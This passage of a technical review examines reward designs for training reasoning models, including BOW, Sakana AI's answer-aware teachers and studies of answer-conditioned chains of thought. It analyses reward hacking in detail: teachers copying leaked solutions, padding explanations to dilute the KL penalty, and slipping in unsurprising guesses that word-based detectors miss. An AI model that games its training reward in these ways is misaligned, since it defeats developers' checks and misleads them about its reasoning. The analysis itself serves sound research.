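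### Results with and without the regulariser

To test next-word prediction, GPT-4.5 rewrote multiple-choice questions as passages missing their last word. One passage ends by saying to cream butter and sugar with "a hand", and the candidates for the next word are "warmer" and "mixer". The policy wrote its reasoning, and the scorer chose a candidate from that reasoning alone. The final answer was the majority choice over ten attempts. The table shows percent accuracy.

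| Benchmark | Qwen, with | Qwen, without | Llama, with | Llama, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 88.4 | 85.8 | 87.9 | 84.7 |
| PIQA | 89.1 | 85.1 | 89.3 | 84.7 |
| StrategyQA | 64.2 | 54.8 | 62.2 | 50.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 65.9 | 71.4 | 67.5 | 74.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 80.0 | 80.6 | 79.1 | 76.9 |
| WinoGrande | 66.8 | 72.1 | 64.7 | 68.6 |
| Average | 75.7 | 75.0 | 75.1 | 73.3 |

The regulariser raised both averages, with much of the improvement coming from StrategyQA, but it lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA and WinoGrande by about 4 to 7 points for both models. TruthfulQA asks about popular misconceptions, and WinoGrande's designers tried to remove sentences that word association could solve. The obvious continuation is unreliable in both, so penalising movement away from the scorer's initial prediction might well reduce accuracy. Shen and colleagues don't test this explanation.

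They also trained a version with a binary reward for a single guess, much as in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*. Its averages on the same six tests were 76.9 for Qwen and 75.1 for Llama, at least as good as BOW's, although the scoring procedure differed slightly.

BOW did better on ten benchmarks in their usual multiple-choice form. The regularised Qwen model averaged 70.8%, compared with 69.7% before training and 66.4% after training with the binary reward. The corresponding figures for Llama were 67.4%, 67.1% and 61.5%. The trained model answers these questions by itself, so a habit of naming words for the scorer can't inflate the result. However, the gains over the untrained models are small, and over half of Qwen's gain comes from WinoGrande.

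In the human evaluation, annotators compared the reasoning of four Qwen models on 150 passages, without knowing which model wrote which. They chose the most thorough reasoning and, separately, the reasoning whose next word best matched their own expectation. They could pick ties, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Model | Most thorough | Best match to the expected word |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48% | 69% |
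| Binary reward | 25% | 67% |
| BOW without the regulariser | 52% | 81% |
| BOW with the regulariser | 83% | 41% |

The regulariser made the reasoning look much more thorough but much less useful for predicting the word. Shen and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and call the regularised descriptions over-general. The first column also partly checks whether the penalty worked as designed, because the revised paper defines thoroughness to include not "collapsing too early to a narrow answer".

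The revision adds two tests of ambiguity. SharedRef uses questions with an unclear reference. HoWN-Simple uses questions about the meaning of words with several senses and counts the responses that give only one. Both tests grade the response to a user, so they can detect premature commitment there, but not whether the reasoning names a word to help the scorer.

### What the penalty misses

The penalty for naming a word is very small if the passage already made that word very likely. Suppose the probabilities after the passage about the nurse are 0.95 for "doctor", 0.04 for "pharmacist" and 0.01 for "surgeon". Reasoning that only names "doctor" changes them to 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and the penalty is 0.006. Removing easy words from the training data reduces the number of such cases, but GPT-4.1 mini judged whether a word needed reasoning, not whether the scorer could already predict it.

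Lists of candidate words can also escape the penalty. With the regulariser, the reasoning about the thunderstorm lists a window, curtain, tent, car window, car and door, along with some broad categories, but doesn't recommend any of them. Without it, the reasoning recommended "window". A longer list can bring the scorer's prediction closer to the one it makes from the passage alone, and the penalty favours this. A list may be the right output when the next word is open-ended, and BOW's prompt asks the policy to list the possible words when there are few of them. For a question with one answer, like the train's arrival time, the same behaviour would produce a list of candidate answers.

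Quoting the passage is another way to avoid the penalty. If z repeats the passage and adds nothing of substance, the scorer's predictions after z should stay close to its predictions after x, which keeps the sum small. The reward is then roughly what the scorer would have given the word from the passage alone, which BOW was designed to prevent.

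## Reinforcement-Learned Teachers, where the policy is shown the solution

BOW's prompt never included the next word, so its policy could name only its own guess. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025), from Sakana AI, instead trains a policy that reads both the question and the reference solution and writes an explanation connecting them. From the first training step, this policy can copy the solution. To discourage copying, the reward includes a penalty for text that a model without the solution would not have predicted.

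### Why the policy gets the solution

A policy learns nothing about a question from an ordinary correctness reward until it solves the question at least once, so this reward works best on models that are already strong. Developers often use a strong model's reasoning as training text for weaker models, which is called distillation. Cetin and colleagues argue that a model used only for this purpose doesn't need to solve anything. Sakana AI compares such a model to a human teacher, who can explain a theorem without rediscovering it.

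The method has five steps:

1. The policy, called the teacher, receives the question x and the solution y*, and writes an explanation z. It is a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters.
2. The program places z between the question and the solution, inside the tags that normally enclose a model's own reasoning.
3. The scorer, another 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, reads this text and gives a probability for each token of z and of y*.
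4. GRPO compares the rewards of 64 explanations of the same question and updates the teacher. The scorer stays frozen.
5. After training, the teacher explains about 17,000 mathematics and coding problems, and Cetin and colleagues fine-tune new models on the results.

The paper also calls the scorer a student, but "student" here means only a model fine-tuned in the last step. Students are tested without the solutions, so a teacher's access to the solutions can't by itself raise the students' results.

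The reference y* is a full written solution, much longer than the reference in VeriFree. It explains the method and ends with a boxed answer or a program, so the answer itself may be only a few of its tokens.

Both models were trained on answer-blind reasoning before reinforcement learning began. Cetin and colleagues briefly fine-tuned the teacher on explanations reformatted from the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model. The scorer had already been trained on reasoning from the same collection. The teacher's first explanations therefore probably looked like attempts to solve the problem, and copying would have had to develop during reinforcement learning.

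### The two terms of the reward

The reward is the likelihood of the solution minus a penalty on the explanation:

- U = average of log p(y*ⱼ) + α × minimum of log p(y*ⱼ)
- K = average of Dₜ + α × maximum of Dₜ
- R = U − λK, with λ = 3 and α = 0.01

Here p(y*ⱼ) is the probability the scorer assigns to token j of the solution, given the question, the explanation and the earlier solution tokens. Dₜ is the KL divergence at token t of the explanation between the teacher's predicted distribution with the solution in its prompt and the scorer's without it.

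Cetin and colleagues chose the constants so that the parts of the reward had roughly the same size on the teacher's initial explanations. Small changes to the constants hardly affected how the explanations ranked. An explanation also loses 1 point if it omits the required tags or exceeds the length limit.

The minimum and maximum keep a single bad token from having almost no effect on the reward when the text is long. In a 1,000-token explanation, each token has a weight of 0.001 in the average, and the maximum adds 0.01 to the weight of the most surprising token, so it counts eleven times as much as any other. In a 200-token solution, the minimum makes the least probable token count three times as much as any other.

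### How the KL term makes copying costly

At each position in the explanation, the divergence is

D = Σ T(w) × ln(T(w) / S(w))

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens w, T(w) is the teacher's probability for w, and S(w) is the scorer's. Both models see the question and the explanation so far, but only the teacher sees the solution. If the teacher is almost certain of its next token, D is close to −ln S(w), which measures how much that token surprises the scorer. A token to which the scorer gives a probability of 0.0025 costs about 6 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

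Suppose again that the scorer gives "15:25" a probability of 0.4 given only the question about the train, and 0.98 after reading the working. For simplicity, treat the time as one token. An explanation that opens with "15:25" has a divergence of −ln 0.4 = 0.92 at that token, while a derivation that ends with it has a divergence of only −ln 0.98 = 0.02. A plain likelihood reward would score the two texts about equally. The KL term separates them because it depends on the text before the answer.

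This differs from the usual KL penalty in reinforcement learning, which compares the policy with an earlier version of itself. That version is given the same prompt, including the solution, so it can also predict copied text. Cetin and colleagues use the usual penalty too, with a weight of 0.04. It didn't prevent copying when they removed the new term, though by their description they left the penalty itself unchanged.

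However, the term barely penalizes repeated mentions of the answer, because the scorer's input includes everything the teacher has already written. The first "15:25" may incur a large penalty, but afterwards the scorer assigns it a high probability. The teacher could incur the large penalty once and then repeat the answer just before the solution, where copying is probably easiest.

### Training without the controls

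Cetin and colleagues trained one new teacher with λ = 0, which removes the KL term, and another with α = 0, which removes the minimum and maximum. They then fine-tuned students on each teacher's explanations. The table shows the students' percent accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH 500) and graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond).

| Training text for the 7-billion-parameter student | AIME 2024 | MATH 500 | GPQA Diamond | Average |
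|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 10.0 | 74.2 | 33.3 | 39.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, edited | 20.0 | 82.0 | 37.8 | 46.6 |
| Teacher with the full reward | 23.3 | 82.8 | 42.4 | 49.5 |
| Teacher without the KL term | 6.7 | 63.8 | 31.8 | 34.1 |
| Teacher without the minimum and maximum | 23.3 | 79.0 | 40.0 | 47.4 |

Without the KL term, the teacher learned to repeat the solution, and its explanations became much shorter. With the full reward, its explanations were on average 39% longer than R1's reasoning. The copying teacher's students performed worse than before fine-tuning. AIME has only 30 problems, so the scores of 6.7 and 23.3 correspond to two and seven correct answers, but the 19-point difference on MATH 500 corresponds to 95 problems.

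The paper prints one of the copied explanations. The problem is to find how many sheets of paper are needed to print N pages double-sided, and the solution is to add one to N, divide by two and round down. The teacher's explanation opens with the solution's first sentence, followed by its "Approach" heading, program and numbered comments on the program. The solution comes after the explanation in the student's training example, so the example contains nearly the same text twice. This is a verbatim leak of a whole worked solution, and the argument in the explanation comes entirely from that solution.

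Removing the minimum and maximum made explanations almost twice as long as R1's and lowered the students' average by only 2.1 points. Cetin and colleagues explain that, without the maximum, a teacher can dilute the penalty for a surprising step by adding text around it. In the printed example, the teacher works out the formula for the sheets of paper, then states it more than a dozen times while repeatedly checking the same small values of N. Each restatement of the formula should add almost no KL.

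These results are strong evidence that an informed teacher will copy if nothing discourages it, and that the KL term prevents wholesale copying. They are weaker evidence about smaller leaks, because the paper doesn't count how often a teacher trained with the full reward states the answer before deriving it, and the ablation compares λ = 3 only with λ = 0.

Cetin and colleagues also tested the reward on a teacher that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning. They used it to generate 16 explanations of each question, ranked these by reward, and trained 16 students, one on each rank. Students trained on higher-ranked explanations did better, with a correlation of over 0.89. The reward therefore identifies useful explanations among those generated before reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning favours explanations that score unusually well, so leaks may be rare before training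 and common afterwards.

### When a leak pays

An illustrative calculation shows how well the penalty holds. Suppose a 1,000-token explanation contains one leaked token with a divergence of 6 nats. This adds 6/1,000 = 0.006 to the average and 0.01 × 6 = 0.06 through the maximum, so the penalty is

3 × (0.006 + 0.06) = 0.198

Suppose the leak raises one token of a 200-token solution from a log-probability of −5 to 0. The average rises by 5/200 = 0.025 and the minimum adds 0.01 × 5 = 0.05, for a gain of 0.075, which is too small to raise the net reward. If that token is the entire solution, the average rises by the full 5 and the gain is 5.05, about 25 times what the leak needs to break even. With these numbers, the leak breaks even when the solution is about 34 tokens long.

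The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The teacher is almost certain of the leaked token, so its divergence is the scorer's surprise.
- Nothing else in the explanation surprises the scorer, and the leak doesn't change the explanation's length.
- The token it helps was the least probable in the solution, and all the others are close to 0.
- It helps only that token, although a real answer may appear several times in a solution.

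The result is sensitive to these assumptions. The table compares each explanation that contains a leak with the same explanation without it. For the last two rows, the scorer gives the solution's tokens an average log-probability of −0.5 and a minimum of −5 when there is no leak.

| Leak | KL penalty | Gain in likelihood | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token, 200-token solution | 0.198 | 0.075 | No |
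| One token, one-token solution | 0.198 | 5.05 | Yes |
| One token, 200-token solution, with another 6-nat token already in the explanation | 0.018 | 0.075 | Yes |
| 20 tokens, each helping a different token of a 200-token solution | 0.54 | 0.55 | Barely |
| The whole 200-token solution and nothing else | 1.65 | 0.55 | No |
| The whole 200-token solution after 800 unsurprising tokens | 0.45 | 0.55 | Yes |

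Most of the penalty on a single token comes from the maximum, which applies only once. If the explanation already contains an equally surprising step, even a legitimate one such as an ingenious substitution, a leak adds only 0.018 to the penalty. The paper doesn't report how large the divergences usually are, so it is unclear how often this happens.

A bare copy of the solution lowers the reward because the scorer finds the text about as improbable in the explanation as it would have in the solution. The penalty is therefore about three times the gain, and any λ above 1 would make the penalty exceed the gain. This fits the ablation, where copying took over at λ = 0. But putting 800 tokens with little divergence in front of the copy reduces the average divergence to a fifth, and the gain then exceeds the penalty. A derivation that made the solution equally probable, and that the scorer also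 found probable, would still score higher than a padded copy, so the reward favors a derivation if the teacher can write one.

With α = 0, a single leaked token would subtract 0.018 from the reward and add 0.025, so even the leak in the first row would increase the reward overall. The teacher trained that way still produced explanations that were better training text than R1's. Such leaks either remained uncommon or did little harm, and the published results don't show which.

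Short answers are the clearest weakness. VeriFree's reference answers had fewer than seven tokens, well below the break-even length. To stop the one-token leak from raising the reward, λ would have to be about 77, and such a heavy penalty might push the teacher toward writing only what the scorer could have written itself. Cetin and colleagues trained on full written solutions, so they didn't test the control on short answers. Applying their reward to short answers would require choosing the constants again.

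### Leaks the scorer would have predicted

The KL term penalises tokens that are unlikely under the scorer, so a leak made of likely tokens gets only a small penalty. Suppose the teacher opens a 1,000-token explanation with "My first guess is 15:25, so let me check." If the scorer would have made that guess with probability 0.4, the penalty is 3 × (0.00092 + 0.0092), or about 0.03, less than a sixth of the penalty on a 6-nat token. A model that couldn't see the answer would be right with this guess 40% of the time, whereas the teacher can be right every time, but a single explanation isn't enough to show this difference.

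Early answers are common enough that a scorer would not assign them a low probability. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) counts how often a model's reasoning states the correct final answer within its first fifth, though a short answer such as "2" can appear there by chance. On MATH 500, the rate was 36.5% for students trained on answer-blind reasoning and 48.7% for students trained on reasoning written with the answer in view. The paper also finds that training on reasoning written with the answer in view is harmful.

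An unsurprising leak incurs an especially small penalty on multiple-choice questions. If the scorer assigns equal probability to four options, naming the right one adds at most ln 4 = 1.39 nats. In a 1,000-token explanation, the resulting penalty is about 0.05.

Hints can be even harder to recognise. A problem might allow three plausible methods, only one of which works. The teacher can pick that method immediately because it has been shown the solution. If the scorer assigns all three methods equal probability, the choice has a surprisal of about 1.1 nats. A good explanation for a learner might well make the same choice, but the reasoning then includes no failed attempts and doesn't show how someone without the solution would have known which method to use.

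In principle, the divergence limits all such leaks together, because its sum over the explanation, averaged over possible solutions, is an upper bound on how much information about the solution the explanation can carry. A total of 6 nats can identify one of about 400 equally likely answers. However, the reward uses the average per token, so at the same average a 10,000-token explanation may carry ten times as much information as a 1,000-token one. Including the maximum per-token divergence in the reward doesn't prevent this, because the teacher can spread the information over many slightly surprising tokens.

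*Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) describes a related limit of this direction of KL. The penalty keeps answer-conditioned reasoning away from text that is improbable under the question-only model, but doesn't make it cover everything that is probable. A teacher can therefore have a low penalty even if it always begins with a plausible guess and never explores an approach that fails.

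### Later tests of the same idea

*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda et al., 2026) is the closest later test. Its teacher also receives extra information and a KL penalty for departing from a model that doesn't have it. The tasks are customer service and travel planning with software tools. The extra information comes from a stronger model's successful attempts, and is either its tool calls, with or without their arguments, or a summary written as a hint. The reward is success at the task, so mentioning the hint doesn't by itself increase the reward.

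Penaloza and colleagues compared four weights for the KL penalty, including zero, in 21 configurations. A weight above zero was important for the best performance in 17 of them, mainly when training updated the teacher. This supports using the penalty to stabilise training, but it doesn't show that the penalty prevents leaks.

They looked for leaks by searching the teacher's messages for words such as "hint", "secret" and "privileged". Even with the KL penalty, the share of attempts containing these words rose during training for all three kinds of information. Subtracting 0.1 from the reward for each such word reduced the share only modestly and didn't noticeably change task performance. The researchers noticed that words like "hint" had a very high divergence, so a large penalty on individual tokens wasn't enough to remove them.

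This test checks only for the listed words, so it can misjudge answer leakage. A teacher can follow the tool calls it was given without using any of those words, and a teacher that mentions a hint may still reason soundly. The words did not become more frequent over training when the model worked without the extra information, so the habit of mentioning a hint didn't carry over.

The teacher and the uninformed model in that work share all their parameters, which makes a small divergence between them hard to interpret, a problem that a frozen scorer avoids. A small divergence can mean that the teacher's text is easy to follow, that the teacher has stopped using the extra information, or, in principle, that the uninformed model has learned to expect the leak. In some runs, the two models' predictions became almost identical early in training, even without a KL penalty, and the teacher learned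 to ignore the extra information. But measuring the divergence from a fixed copy of the original model made performance worse, and training sometimes collapsed.

*Multimodal Continuous Reasoning via Asymmetric Mutual Variational Learning* (2026) analyses how leaks spread between a model that sees the answer and one that doesn't, when both reason in numerical vectors instead of words. If the answer shifts the first model's reasoning, a KL term in one direction can pass that shift on to the second. The paper proposes a KL term in both directions to counteract this. In Sakana AI's setup, a leak can't change the scorer, which is frozen, but the students can learn it because they train directly on the teacher's explanations.

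*RAVR* (2025) also trains reasoning with the reference answer in view and uses a KL term to connect it to question-only reasoning. Removing the term led to slight gains on mathematics, which seems to conflict with Sakana AI's ablation. The paper attributes the gains to the two kinds of reasoning being similar in mathematics. The two results may not actually conflict, because RAVR trains the question-only reasoning directly as well. Without the KL term, the answer-conditioned reasoning becomes a side task, so any copying in it would do less damage than in text that students learn to imitate.

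Without this kind of training, teachers shown the solution seem to leak much less. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) prompted models to give a student feedback on mathematics and linguistics problems, and a separate model judged whether each reply gave away information that trivially solved the problem. At most 5% of replies did, even when the teacher had the answer or the full solution, though teachers with neither leaked less. The comparison is loose because feedback on an attempt differs from a full explanation, but it suggests that the copying in Sakana AI's ablation came more from the reward than from having the solution in the prompt.

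Later rewards for teachers can create the same incentive. *Sherpa* (2026) gives a teacher a draft solution and rewards it for how much more often a student solves the problem after a tutoring conversation than without one. Telling the student the answer would also increase this difference. The student's score without tutoring would cancel within a group, as RLPR's baseline does.

Another option is to show the teacher less. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) reviews methods in which a model learns from a better-informed copy of itself. In one of these methods, the copy sees only the first half of a worked solution, without the answer. The review also cites a comparison of five kinds of extra information, in which hints that described each step without carrying it out scored 71.3, against 63.0 with no extra information. In the train example, such a hint might be "First find how many minutes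 remain until the next full hour." A teacher with only this hint has no arrival time to copy, though it could still work one out or guess.

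## What training on answer-conditioned reasoning does to a model

Developers were already training models on answer-conditioned reasoning before Sakana AI built its teachers. They commonly show a model the answer to a question it can't solve, ask for reasoning that reaches that answer, and train on the result. In July 2026, Lee and colleagues measured the harm from this practice in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*. Sakana AI's copying teacher had harmed its students too, but its explanations were much shorter than the other teachers'. Lee and colleagues changed only the prompt and controlled for length.

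### STaR and the answer as a hint

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a 6-billion-parameter model on its own reasoning in repeated rounds. The model tried every question, and they kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer. For each question it got wrong, they put the answer in the prompt as a hint and let it try again. They then removed the hint and trained the model as if it had written the second attempt unaided. They called this use of hints rationalisation.

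Rationalisation raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, from 68.8% to 72.5%, and on GSM8K from 10.1% to 10.7%. The CommonsenseQA gain may come partly from extra data, since rationalisation let the model train on 86.7% of the questions instead of 69.7%. On GSM8K, hinted reasoning covered only 0.5% of the training questions, too few to show much about its effect. Zelikman and colleagues also describe reasoning that chose the right option but asserted without explanation that it had the property the question asked for.

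### TRICE and two meanings of conditioning

Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, treat the reasoning as a latent (hidden) variable, as JEPO and LaTRO later did. Their method, TRICE, maximises the log-probability of the answer, summed over all possible reasonings. The gradient is an average of ∇log p(z|x) over reasonings drawn from

p(z|x,y*) = p(z|x) · p(y*|x,z) / p(y*|x)

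The posterior over reasoning given the reference answer y* is the model's answer-blind distribution, reweighted towards reasoning that leads to y*. If each chain of reasoning determines its answer, sampling from this posterior is equivalent to generating reasoning without seeing y* and keeping only the samples that reach it. Putting y* in the prompt gives a different distribution, although people describe both as conditioning on the answer.

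Suppose a model tries to find the train's arrival time without seeing the answer. In half its attempts it works out the time, and 70% of those attempts are correct. In the other half it states a time without any working, and 40% are correct. Of all the correct attempts, 64% contain working. If the model could read "15:25" in its prompt, it could skip the working every time and still be correct.

TRICE uses a hinted prompt only to get an initial rationale for each question. The model then writes new rationales without the hint, and each correct one replaces the stored one. TRICE reached 74.7% on GSM8K, against 53.5% for STaR. Phan and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to STaR memorising a fixed set of rationales and neglecting hard questions, so the gap doesn't measure harm from hints.

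They also tried training a second model to propose the reasoning when given the answer. Sometimes it learned to write nothing. When careful tuning prevented that, it imitated the blind model, which isn't given the answer, almost to the end of the reasoning. It then copied in the correct answer, even when the reasoning had led to a different one. A check for early answers would miss this verbatim leak because it comes in the last line. In one run, the second model's KL divergence from the blind model was about 0.61 nats over the whole reasoning and 42.5 nats over the final answer.

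### The same problems with and without the answer

Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write reasoning for mathematics problems under two prompts, one containing only the problem and one that also gave the answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. They kept only correct reasoning, and only for the 935 problems the model solved under both prompts. They then fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-8B, the students, with identical settings, one on the reasoning from each prompt. Neither student's prompts included the answer during training or testing.

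The table shows percent accuracy, averaged over three training runs. The results for the two programming benchmarks come from a repeat of the experiment with 379 coding problems, in which a reference program was shown in place of the answer and only code that passed its tests was kept.

| Test | Student of answer-blind reasoning | Student of answer-conditioned reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4 | 90.5 |
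| MATH-500 | 95.1 | 78.9 |
| Minerva Math | 48.7 | 38.5 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7 | 44.4 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 68.3 | 58.8 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 72.8 | 63.6 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 54.8 | 54.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (multiple choice) | 37.6 | 40.2 |

Before fine-tuning, the model scored 95.2 on MATH-500. Training on its own blind reasoning therefore left its score almost unchanged, and nearly the whole gap arose because training on answer-conditioned text made the model worse. The gap was zero on the easiest MATH-500 problems and around 20 points on the two hardest levels. The programming results vary more between runs, and the HumanEval+ gap is only 1.6 standard errors.

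Length doesn't explain the result. Answer-conditioned reasoning was shorter, with a median of about 18,200 characters, compared with 24,700 for blind reasoning. But when Lee and colleagues cut each piece of blind reasoning to the length of its answer-conditioned counterpart and kept the correct answer, the student trained on it still scored 95.0 on MATH-500. The same control barely reduced the blind student's advantage in programming.

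Although the damaged student was trained on shorter text, it wrote longer reasoning in tests than the blind student. In one run, it failed to produce an answer within 32,768 tokens on 7.4% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 0.4% for the blind student. On problems that both students finished, it was still 7 to 10 points less accurate. Lee and colleagues suggest that it had never learned to search for an unknown answer.

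They found no reliable difference on multiple-choice questions, which they attribute to such questions needing little derivation. But these were the same students, trained on mathematics, so the result shows only that the damage didn't spread to choosing among options. It doesn't show what training on answer-conditioned reasoning about multiple-choice questions would do.

### The answer-first rate

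Lee and colleagues compare the two sets of reasoning by their answer-first rate, the share of reasonings that state the correct answer within their first fifth. The rate was 26.6% for blind reasoning and 47.4% for answer-conditioned reasoning. The gap was wider within the first twentieth, where 13.3% of blind reasonings and 41.9% of answer-conditioned ones stated the answer. The students also learned to state the answer early, as their responses to MATH-500 showed.

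The rise in this rate also predicted how much accuracy other models lost. Across eight models, each trained on its own reasoning, the rise ranged from −0.2 to 26.6 points and the loss of accuracy from 1.2 to 29.8 points, with a correlation of 0.96. For a Llama-based model from Nvidia, the researchers predicted a loss of 17.4 points before training and observed 17.6. They excluded a ninth model, which had the largest rise (45.5 points), because both of its students fell below 5% accuracy, so the relationship is untested for rises that large.

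A correlation between models doesn't show which reasonings do the harm. Lee and colleagues therefore divided the 935 answer-conditioned reasonings into 438 that state the answer in the first fifth and 497 that don't, and trained a student on each set. Two more students trained on the blind reasoning for the same problems, in case the problems themselves differed. These are the MATH-500 scores from one run:

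| Problems | Blind reasoning | Answer-conditioned reasoning | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with an early answer | 94.0 | 64.2 | 29.8 |
| The others | 94.8 | 86.2 | 8.6 |

The two losses differ by 21.2 points, and by an average of 16.9 over three runs. Reasoning that states the answer early therefore causes most of the harm, though the rest of the reasoning is harmful too.

An early answer isn't always harmful. On the first group of problems, 48.9% of the blind reasonings also stated the answer in their first fifth, and the student trained on them scored 94.0. But in the answer-conditioned set, deleting only the line that first states the answer, typically 1.4% of the text, raised the student's score from 64.2 to 88.8. This may be because a blind model usually either does some quick working before giving an early answer or guesses and then checks the guess, whereas the informed model often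 gives the answer with nothing before it. The figures for the first twentieth fit this explanation, but no experiment compared the two kinds of early answer directly.

### Seeing the answer or arguing towards it

The answer-conditioned prompt shows the model the answer and asks for reasoning that leads to it. Lee and colleagues kept the answer visible but changed the request to separate the effects of the two.

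| Prompt | MATH-500 accuracy of the student |
|---|---|
| Answer hidden | 95.1 |
| Answer visible, reason towards it | 78.9 |
| Answer visible, derive first and state it only at the end | 90.7 |
| Answer visible, neutral "final-check" wording | 93.7 |
| Answer visible, neutral "out-of-band" wording | 94.3 |

Most of the harm came from asking the model to reason towards the answer. Showing it the answer without that request lowered the score by about one point, perhaps two, judging by a blind student that was trained with the same memory-saving settings as the neutral ones and scored 96.2 in a single run. Asking the model to derive the answer first recovered 11.8 of the 16.2 points and lowered the answer-first rate from 47.4% to 36.0%.

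Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, give a reason for caution about such instructions. They told a model that could see the answer not to reveal it until the end. Its reasoning then shared slightly fewer distinctive words with the answer, but depended on it more by another measure. This measure is a scaled score of how much more certain the model is of each next token when it can see the answer than when it can't, and it rose from 47.5 to 52.5. Their explanation is that a model has to keep track of an answer to avoid stating it.

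In their tests, Qwen3-8B scored 70.0% on AIME 2025 before training, 33.3% after training on ordinary answer-conditioned reasoning, and 35.0% when the reasoning came from the prompt that withheld the answer. The latter prompt recovered very little of the loss, unlike the derive-first prompt. Some of the fall may come from the change of subject, since the training questions were general chatbot requests with little competition mathematics, and the AIME comparison includes no student trained on blind reasoning. The two prompts also differ, since Lee and colleagues asked for a derivation from scratch as well as a late answer.

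Their own remedy was to have the model first write an abstract plan, with steps such as "calculate the ratio" but no values, and then reason from it. After they further trained the model that wrote the plans, the student scored 44.2% on AIME, still far below the untrained model.

### What the filters remove

A correctness filter compares the final answer with y*. A model that reads y* in its prompt can pass this check whatever reasoning it writes first, so the filter accepts both a derivation and a justification worked backwards from y*. Lee and colleagues applied the same filter to both sets of reasoning and still found the 16.2-point gap. Running the code didn't catch the problem either, because every program in the harmful set passed its tests.

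Filtering out reasoning that states the answer early recovers a little over a third of the loss. The filter left 497 examples, and students trained on them averaged 85.1% over three runs, compared with 78.9% for the full set. Such a filter would also reject many harmless examples of blind reasoning, and it would miss an answer pasted in at the end, which is where Phan and colleagues' second model put it. Filters that look for particular wording have similar problems, which the next section covers.

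Using hints only for failed questions, as STaR does, reduces the damage but doesn't remove it. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture in which 45.8% of the reasoning came from hints. It scored 91.2% on MATH-500, compared with 95.2% when trained without the hinted part. This needn't contradict STaR's own results, because STaR's clearest gain was on multiple choice, and its model was weak enough to benefit from almost any usable reasoning on questions it couldn't solve.

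### GeneralThinker: answer-blind text, answer-conditioned credit

Some newer methods keep the answer out of the policy's prompt while it writes, but use an answer-conditioned model to decide what to reward. In *GeneralThinker* (May 2026), the policy writes its reasoning blind and earns log p(y*|x,z). The same policy then reads the question again with y* in the prompt and scores each token of the finished reasoning:

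s = log p(token | x, y*, earlier tokens) − log p₀(token | x, earlier tokens)

Here p₀ is the frozen original model, which isn't given y*. Tokens that become more probable when the model is given the answer receive more of the credit.

This can favour stating the answer early. Suppose the reasoning about the train opens with "15:25", and this token has a probability of 0.98 with the answer in view and 0.4 without it. Its score is ln(0.98/0.4) = 0.90. At the end of a derivation, the probability might be 0.98 in both cases, which would give a score of 0. The policy still can't copy the answer, but a correct guess gets more credit at the beginning than at the end. Sakana AI's teacher reward subtracts a penalty for much the same difference, whereas *GeneralThinker* adds credit for it.

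The method has guards that keep this effect small. It rescales the scores within each reasoning to an average of zero, limits extreme values to two standard deviations, and converts the result into a weight w between −1 and 1. The final advantage of a token is

A + 0.1 · |A| · w

where A is the advantage of the whole reasoning. If A is 1.7, each token gets between 1.53 and 1.87. A token can never gain credit in a reasoning that scored below its group's average.

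The guards were meant to stabilise training. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, adding token scores without them raised average accuracy on mathematics and science from 31.5% to 31.9% but lowered it on general knowledge from 36.4% to 34.3%. With both guards, the averages were 34.0% and 37.0%. But the evidence for a benefit is fragile. More than half of the gain in mathematics and science comes from one small competition test, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 20% to 30%. Replacing the 0.1 in the formula with 0.05, 0.2 or 0.4 gave a general-knowledge average of 34% to 35%, below the 36.4% achieved without token scores.

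The paper acknowledges that the scores may follow "answer-revealing cues", but doesn't measure how often they do. Comparing the answer-first rate with and without the token scores would test this directly.

### P2S: model solutions chosen by likelihood

Zhong and colleagues use answer-conditioned text more directly in P2S. The policy writes several candidate solutions with the reference answer y* in its prompt. P2S discards any in the wrong format and keeps the one with the highest log p(y*|x,z). When the policy reasons without seeing y*, P2S rewards most steps for making the rest of the kept solution more probable.

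The P2S paper recognises that solutions written with the answer in view can be flawed or trivial. It relies on the likelihood to filter these out, which the likelihood is poorly suited to do. If one candidate derives 15:25 and raises the answer's probability to 0.97, and another only states it and reaches 0.98, P2S keeps the second. Peng and colleagues treat nearly the same quantity as a warning sign. One of their measures of dependence on the answer is the share of the answer's initial improbability that the reasoning removes. For a single question, this measure ranks candidates in the same order as P2S's score, apart from ties at the limits of the scale. P2S therefore keeps the candidate that this measure would mark as the most dependent on the answer, although that candidate may also be a sound derivation.

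P2S limits the exposure by using the model solution only when no blind attempt in the group is correct. Otherwise, the whole group gets an ordinary reward for its final answers. A blind attempt that guesses the correct answer, "15:25", and gives it as its final answer would therefore prevent the model solution from being used. An attempt that hints at the answer with "a little before half past three" and then concludes 15:35 could still earn credit for making the solution's last line more probable.

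On DROP, a reading test with questions that involve counting and arithmetic, the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 70.7% across three automatic judges. It averaged 68.4% without the credit for steps and 66.2% when the program chose the answer-conditioned model solution at random instead of by likelihood. Using a random solution was therefore worse than using none, but choosing one by likelihood helped. The trained model's responses settled at about 150 tokens, compared with 60 for a comparison method, so it wasn't reduced to giving bare answers. But Zhong and colleagues don't report what the chosen solutions looked like or how many stated the answer before deriving it.

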